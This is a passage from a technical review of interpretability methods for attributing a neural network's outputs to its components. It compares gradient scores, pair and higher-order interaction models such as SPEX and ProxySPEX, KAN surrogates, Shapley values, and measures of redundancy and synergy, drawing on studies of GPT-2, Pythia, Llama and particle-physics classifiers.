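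*RelP* (2025) also changes the backward pass, using coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* still multiplies the activation difference by the gradient but, as in GIM, halves the gradient through the product inside gated MLPs. It computes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, so its scores estimate denoising effects.

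### Redundancy and gradient rankings

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested how well gradients rank components in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each network had four layers and 20 components (16 heads and four MLPs). Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers, tested them on longer lists, and measured the drop in accuracy after replacing one component's output with its average.

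The rank correlation between gradient size and this drop averaged 0.72 over nine reversal networks and 0.27 over ten sorting networks. Among the sorting networks, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. The averages were similar with zero ablation, at 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

In the sorting networks, gradients overestimated the effects of many heads in the second layer and underestimated the effects of many in the last. Ablating one of the overestimated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating all of a network's overestimated components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye concludes that these components are redundant and that their joint effect is 14 times what the individual results predict.

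The factor of 14 is the ratio of the joint drop to the average single drop. The networks had about 3.5 overrated heads each, so the single drops would sum to around 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times that. The effect varies greatly between networks. In one, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14, less than twice as much. In another, ablating the components one at a time did no harm on average, but ablating them together reduced accuracy from 73% to zero.

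Accuracy may exaggerate the redundancy, because Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place. Some of the gap between single and joint effects could therefore appear even if the logits were additive, as with the flipped decisions that Khemais analysed.

Ye's gradient score is the average size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, divided by the square root of the number of weights. It measures sensitivity to small weight changes in any direction. It too differs from attribution patching, because it does not multiply the gradient by the change an ablation makes. On sorting, this gradient averaged 0.172 for heads in the second layer and 0.052 in the last, so a head's position in the network affects its rank. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) likewise argues that gradient and ablation scores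 measure different quantities, and derives their disagreement across transformer layers from how gradients flow through the residual stream.

A gradient ranking that fails for single effects may still identify an important group of components, as it did in the sorting networks. Ablating the two most overrated components there lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated. On reversal the order was the opposite, with drops of 10.1 points for the overrated pair and 36.4 for the underrated pair.

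### A linear graph without gradients

The frozen graph in *Every Component Is a Lookup* also gives additive scores, but it doesn't use a gradient. Chen and colleagues score a component by how much its output contributes to the quantities that determine later attention patterns and MLP activations. They measure how much the contribution varies across the positions a head can attend to for attention, and the size of the contribution to the neurons' inputs for an MLP.

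They compared these scores with the effects of knockouts in five Pythia models. Each knockout subtracted one component's output from the input of either all later attention layers or all later MLPs. The effect was the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on 200 held-out sentences. The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects, computed within each layer and then averaged.

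| Model | Components tested | Cut from attention | Cut from MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The correlations are high at every size, but Chen and colleagues selected five components per layer with scores spread across the observed range, and these are easier to rank than a random sample. Each knockout removed a single component, so the test does not show whether the scores of several components add up to their joint effect.

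A component can also contribute much to the computation without mattering for the task. When Chen and colleagues traced the answer backwards through GPT-2 small on IOI, heads in the first layer scored high. They scored equally high on control prompts with no repeated name, where heads known to belong to the circuit appeared less often. The first-layer heads behave like a constant bias, which can be detected only by comparing with a second prompt.

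### When gradient scores suffice

Gradient scores work best for small changes. Kramár and colleagues recommend them for neurons and individual heads, which they describe as more linear than larger components, but are less sure about whole layers or groups of layers. The gradient rankings were only somewhat less effective when the researchers replaced activations in one passage of ordinary text with those from an unrelated passage, so the two prompts need not match closely.

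Gradient estimates are also accurate only if attention is unsaturated, unless the method recomputes the softmax. For attention components in Pythia-12B, on the prompt about a city's country, most of the improvement came from correcting the scores of queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neuron effects averaged over many prompts, because a neuron's output does not pass straight into a softmax.

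When components have little redundancy, a component's single effect is a fair guide to its importance in a group, so a good gradient estimate of that effect is useful too. The multiple-choice results in Qwen suggest that single effects are a less reliable guide when there is more redundancy, since even exact values gave a circuit no better than the gradient did. Predicting the size of a joint effect also requires ruling out serial dependence.

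## Adding terms for pairs and larger groups

When components interact, the natural remedy is to give the interactions their own terms. The simplest extended model adds one coefficient for every pair:

g(C′) = b + Σ wᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the intact components and the second over pairs in which both components are intact. The redundant pair from the hand-worked examples needs only one such term, with a coefficient of −2.

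Adding pair terms raises R² by the share of the variance that pairs explain and a sum of component scores does not. For the eight interchangeable heads, any four of which give the full output, adding all 28 pairs at α = 0.5 raises R² from 0.71 to 0.96, which leaves 4% of the variance for larger groups. However, the extended model still predicts an output of 0.82 for the intact network, when the actual output is 1.

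The number of terms grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A regression could still estimate the pair terms from some tens of thousands of runs per input. The 82,944 weight rows of the ViT-B/16 form about 3.4 billion pairs, roughly 17,000 times the number of ablated runs that Shah and colleagues used for that network. At this scale, researchers have to assume that most interactions are negligible and search for the rest.

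### Searching for a few large interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that few interactions matter and that those few involve small groups. The first assumption looks reasonable in one well-studied case. When Gong and colleagues mapped the pair interactions among the known IOI heads, the strong ones formed a block between the name movers and their backups.

SPEX uses the Fourier expansion at α = 0.5. Each term is then a coefficient times +1 or −1, and switching any member of the group flips the sign. The search for large coefficients has three steps:

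1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. On these masks, many groups produce the same pattern of signs, so the outputs reveal only the total coefficient of each batch of indistinguishable groups. If few coefficients are large, most batches contain at most one of them.
2. Run the 256 masks again with a fixed set of components switched in every mask. A batch's coefficient changes sign if its dominant group shares an odd number of members with that set, so each rerun answers one yes-or-no question about who is in the group. Switching one component at a time would take N reruns. SPEX chooses the sets with an error-correcting code, which can identify a group of up to five members from about 5·log₂N reruns.
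3. Repeat this for three independent families of masks. After identifying a group in one family, subtract its coefficient from the others, which may isolate further groups there.

The total is about 3·256·5·log₂N runs, or 38,000 for N = 1,000. There are more than eight trillion groups of five among 1,000 components.

Kang and colleagues applied the method to parts of the input, masking words or sentences instead of ablating parts of the network. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effect of new masks up to 20% better than sums did, measured by R². In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave wrong answers 92% of the time to a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Shapley values attributed the errors to the word "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions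 at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym changed little, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

### Decision trees as a shortcut

Tens of thousands of runs per input are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* uses about a tenth as many by adding a third assumption, that if a group such as {1, 2, 3} has a large coefficient, then its subsets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} probably do too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the subsets that left out one member of such a group also had coefficients among the largest.

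The method runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the error left by the earlier ones. A tree that splits on whether component 2 is intact, and then on whether component 3 is, can represent their interaction. The Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly from the fitted trees, and about 200 coefficients were enough to match the full fit.

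On four datasets of text and images, ProxySPEX improved R² by about 15% to 25% over a sum fitted with lasso. The sum stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX continued to gain, so the gap isn't due to having too few masks. For input words and image patches, interactions therefore account for a substantial part of the variance that a sum leaves unexplained.

Trees can miss some interactions because they are fitted one split at a time. If the output depends on whether an odd number of three components are intact, no single split improves the prediction, so the fitting procedure has no basis for choosing the first one. *ProxySPEX* confirms that trees do poorly on an artificial function built from ten five-way interactions without the smaller interactions among their subsets.

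Large redundant groups are also hard to find with random masks. At α = 0.5, one mask in 2,048 removes all three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small, so 5,000 masks would contain that combination two or three times.

### Attention heads in Llama

The experiment on network components used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 231 multiple-choice questions about US history. The researchers studied three groups of 96 heads separately, in layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. For each group they drew 5,000 random sets of heads, set the outputs of the rest to zero and measured accuracy on 120 of the questions. This took about 2.5 hours on one H100 processor. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned network on the other 111 questions.

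In all three groups, the networks pruned with interaction terms were more accurate than those pruned with a lasso sum or with the best of 5,000 random choices. Butler and colleagues report that pruning could raise accuracy above that of the intact model. In the early layers, the heads contributed largely independently. Interactions became more important in later layers, and most of them were between heads in the same layer, even though these heads cannot receive each other's output and there are only 1,488 same-layer pairs, compared with 3,072 pairs in different layers.

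The ablation itself may have produced some of these interactions. After zeroing heads, the researchers multiplied the layer's remaining output by 32 divided by the number of heads left. With 16 heads left, the output of each is doubled, so a head's contribution depends on how many others in its layer are missing. But they rescaled the early layers the same way, so rescaling alone does not explain why interactions grow with depth. Using accuracy as the measure may also produce interactions, because a question's score changes only when the model's answer flips.

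*ProxySPEX* compares the pruned networks by accuracy and gives no R² for the heads. Better pruning shows that the interaction terms contain useful information, but not how much variance they explain beyond what a sum explains. The 15% to 25% improvement applies only to inputs.

### Learned curves instead of fixed scores

Another option is to replace the linear formula with a small neural network. Mammeri and Gagné (2025) did this for COAR, using a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). A KAN puts a learned curve on every connection and adds up the results at every node. Curves and sums are enough to build interactions, as in

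x₂x₃ = ½·[(x₂ + x₃)² − x₂² − x₃²].

After the fit, the mixed derivative ∂²g/∂x₂∂x₃ is the pair's interaction score. The abstract reports that the surrogate predicts the ablated outputs of standard image classifiers better than the linear fit does, but calls the results preliminary. If the training runs only switch components on or off, they determine the surrogate's values at those settings but not its derivatives in between, so the interaction scores may depend on the shape of the curves.

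*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (Laatu, Bal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to networks that classify jets, the narrow sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The study extends the mathematics of component attribution to triples, but its components are the particles in a jet, so it does not ablate any part of a network.

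For each jet of up to 32 particles, they made small random changes to the particles' measured properties 50,000 times and trained a KAN with at most 5,832 parameters to predict the shift in the classifier's output. They tested it on 10,000 further perturbations. They used two types of classifier, a plain transformer and the Particle Transformer, whose attention also receives measurements of every pair of particles, such as the angle between them. The table gives the range of median R² over three kinds of jet.

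| Transformer blocks | Plain transformer | Particle Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |
| 2 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.995–0.999 |
| 4 | 0.866–0.927 | 0.996–0.998 |
| 8 | 0.852–0.878 | 0.990–0.995 |

Laatu and colleagues did not report fitting a plain sum to the same perturbations, so the table doesn't show how much the higher-order terms contribute. They may contribute very little, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. For example, if x₂ and x₃ vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a sum explains 99.5% of the variance in the product x₂x₃. For the same reason, a surrogate can reach an R² of 0.99 and still get the interactions wrong.

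To find out which particles interact, they compared the surrogate's scores with energy correlators, which physicists use to detect whether a jet has two or three prongs. A pair contributes a lot to the two-particle correlator if both particles have high momentum and are far apart. Among the 256 pairs that contributed most, the rank correlation between contribution and interaction score was about 0.3 for the eight-block Particle Transformer on two-pronged jets and about zero for the plain transformer. For triples, the correlation was weaker but still positive in the Particle Transformer.

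The difference between the architectures may be partly due to how well the surrogates fit. In the plain transformer, both the correlations and the KAN's R² fell as blocks were added. Poorly estimated interactions would not correlate with anything, regardless of what the network had learned.

### Shapley values and shared credit

Shapley values keep one score per component and divide each interaction among its members. Suppose one switches the components on in a random order and records how much each raises the output when its turn comes. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. In terms of the Möbius expansion,

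φᵢ = sᵢ + ½·Σ Iᵢⱼ + ⅓·Σ Iᵢⱼₖ + …,

so each member receives half of a pair interaction or a third of a triple interaction. Regression scores have α and α² in place of ½ and ⅓. The Shapley values add up to the effect of ablating everything, and interchangeable components get equal scores, which is why they are considered a fair way to assign credit.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) introduced Shapley values for the parts of a deep network. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Exact values would require all 2^N ablations, so the paper estimated them from samples, using a bandit algorithm that concentrates the runs on finding the top-ranked filters. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) later used neurons' Shapley values to find those most responsible for changes in a network's predictions.

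In the network y = x₁ + 2·max(x₂, x₃), the Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1, compared with single effects of 1, 0 and 0.

| Ablated components | True fall in output | Sum of single effects | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Summing Shapley values predicts the damage correctly when both members of the redundant pair are ablated, but not when only one is. Ranking by Shapley value correctly places components 2 and 3 level with component 1, which helps if the aim is to wreck the network by removing the highest-ranked components. But for ablating components 1 and 2, the same values predict twice the true damage. Each of the eight interchangeable heads has a Shapley value of 1/8, so the predicted loss from ablating four is half the output, although the true loss is zero.

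On the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an interaction of +0.216 between MLPs 1 and 2 of GPT-2 small. If these two MLPs are the only players, splitting the interaction equally between them raises their scores from 0.374 and 0.517 to 0.482 and 0.625. The scores now add up to the effect of ablating both MLPs, but they overestimate the effect of ablating MLP 1 alone by 29% and MLP 2 alone by 21%.

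Shapley values average over all ablation fractions, so half the weight falls on networks missing more than half of their components. In a ResNet, zeroing 15% of the filters already causes a large drop in accuracy, so most of the average comes from networks that hardly work. Shapley values are therefore a poor guide to the effect of ablating 5% of the filters.

### When redundancy and synergy cancel

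A pair term is a single number, so opposite effects can cancel in it. In the majority vote among three components, for example, pair interactions of +1 and −1 average to zero at α = 0.5.

Information theory has a similar problem with co-information, a common measure of how two sources jointly inform about a target. It is positive for redundancy and negative for synergy, which is information that the sources reveal only together. As *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) explains, co-information is zero when redundancy and synergy are equal. Suppose both sources contain the same random bit c, the first also contains a bit a, and the second a bit b. If the target consists of c and whether a and b differ, there is one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, so the co-information is zero. Williams and Beer proposed separate quantities for redundant, unique and synergistic information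 in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). They also showed that with three sources, pure synergy and pure redundancy give the same co-information.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, adapt this separation to trained models. For a component i and a set C of other intact components, they measure the gain, which is how much restoring i lowers the loss. They then define

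- uniqueness U as the smallest gain over all sets C,
- redundancy R as the gain with no other component intact, minus U,
- synergy S as the largest gain minus the gain with no other component intact.

When these definitions are applied to the output instead of a loss, each member of the redundant pair 2·max(x₂, x₃) has an R of 2 and an S of 0, and each member of the serial pair 2·x₂·x₃ has an R of 0 and an S of 2. Every component in the majority vote has an R of 0 and an S of 1, so the definitions miss the vote's redundancy, which appears only when another component is intact. Aghilar and colleagues detect it with two other scores, which record the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy for each pair of components over all states of the others. Both scores are 1 in the majority vote.

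The main theorem uses three random bits and a target that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If any bit is replaced at random, a perfect predictor is right only half the time, so its squared error averages ½. The error falls to zero only when all three bits are intact, so the whole effect is a three-way interaction. Some standard pair scores are zero here, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give each pair a score of magnitude ¼. The new definitions give each bit an S of ½.

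Aghilar and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove impossibility in all cases. A model with one three-way term would also represent the example exactly. The theorem shows the risk of stopping at pairs for functions with no lower-order interactions at all, which the hierarchy assumption in *ProxySPEX* excludes.

An experiment with GPT-2 small on the IOI task measured all 1,024 combinations of intact and mean-ablated heads for ten selected heads. The table gives the average strongest synergy and redundancy for pairs with the listed roles.

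| Roles | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Most of this agrees with the known circuit. Heads that feed one another show synergy, and the duplicate-token and induction heads, which both signal a repeated name, are redundant. The name movers show both effects, depending on which other heads are missing, so their near-additivity in the intact model evidently does not hold in every state of the circuit. The paper says redundancy dominates in pairs with the same role, but in its averages synergy is larger than redundancy for both roles. Each figure is a maximum over 256 states of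 the other eight heads, so it may describe a state that rarely occurs in random ablations.

The scores for single heads are harder to interpret. The gain with no other component intact is defined as the gain from restoring one head while the other nine are ablated. The paper also equates it with the effect of mean-ablating one head in activation patching, but the two quantities normally differ, as the gap between denoising and noising head 9.9 showed. The pair scores avoid this ambiguity because the difference that defines them is the same whether one starts from the intact or the ablated heads.

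The terms "redundancy" and "synergy" can mislead when one compares studies, because different studies may apply them to the same kind of interaction. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablates learned features in a model of gene activity and measures the effect on features in a later layer. In earlier work on 20 pairs, every joint effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. Tests of eight triples led to the conclusion that this redundancy deepens as groups grow. But a joint effect smaller than the sum is a negative interaction, which Aghilar and colleagues would count as synergy. Serial dependence also produces this shortfall, and so could two features that change many of the same later features. In either case the sum overestimates the damage, whereas it underestimates the damage from ablating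 GPT-2's name movers and their backups together.
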